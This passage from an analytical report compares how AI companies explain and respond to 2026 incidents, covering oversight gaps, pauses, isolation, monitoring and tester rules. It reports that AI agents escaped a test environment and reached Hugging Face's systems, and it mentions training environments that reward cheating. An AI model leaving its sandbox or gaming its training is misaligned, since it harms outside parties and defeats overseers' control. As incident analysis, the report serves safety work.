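| Management decisions | Partly: missing safeguards, but not who decided | Outside the agreed scope | Partly: training environments outpaced checks | No |
| Schedule pressure | No | Outside the agreed scope | Only by implication | No |
| Contractors | Not applicable to this internal test | Not applicable to this internal test | Yes | Meta blames its contractor |
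| Missed feedback | Yes | Outside the agreed scope | Yes | No |
| Earlier warnings | Yes, from May | Only briefly | Yes, in documents about earlier models | No |
| Where the explanation stops | Poor escalation of warnings | The agents' reasoning and the test | Checks that fell behind | Meta: a misconfiguration. Google: the model's behaviour |

OpenAI and Anthropic both explain their incidents as more than a misconfiguration or a badly behaved model, but they leave the organisational questions partly open. OpenAI describes its report as an account of "technical lessons" and says it is still reviewing its processes. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, reports that the firm's experts also found broader governance questions unanswered. Anthropic is still analysing its incidents and plans an independent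 review with METR.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests, briefly paused internal ones, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A pause removes the danger only while it lasts, so its longer-term value depends on what has to change before work resumes.

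| What the change acts on | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it; staff moved to security, safety and alignment | Rules for outside testers; stricter criteria for dismissing warnings about training environments |
| The technical surroundings | Stronger isolation; monitoring of training and tests in which its most capable models use tools | Stronger isolation; software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person |
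| The model | Training to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions | Repair of training environments that reward cheating |

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of an effort that began in April, so it was not a response to the July disclosures.

In June, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI's most specific organisational change is a rule that staff must pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

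OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a problem. If it meets both targets, it would pause a dangerous run within about an hour. That would have been soon enough in July, when the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems. An hour might be too long with faster agents, and OpenAI eventually wants automatic shutdowns for severe problems. Its September safety case proposal would add a review before training continues.

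Anthropic's rules for outside testers are close to what Leveson would call safety constraints. By default, a test environment must have no internet access, and testers should verify this before every test. They should also confirm that the tasks are possible, tell the model what it may not do, and monitor it throughout. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, but it does not say how it will check that they comply.

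These changes resemble system safety, but the companies may not have taken them from Leveson or her followers. OpenAI presents isolation and limited permissions as core principles of computer security. Engineers who run large online services have also long used incident timelines, on-call staff and rules for escalating problems, and those practices alone could have led the companies to the same changes.
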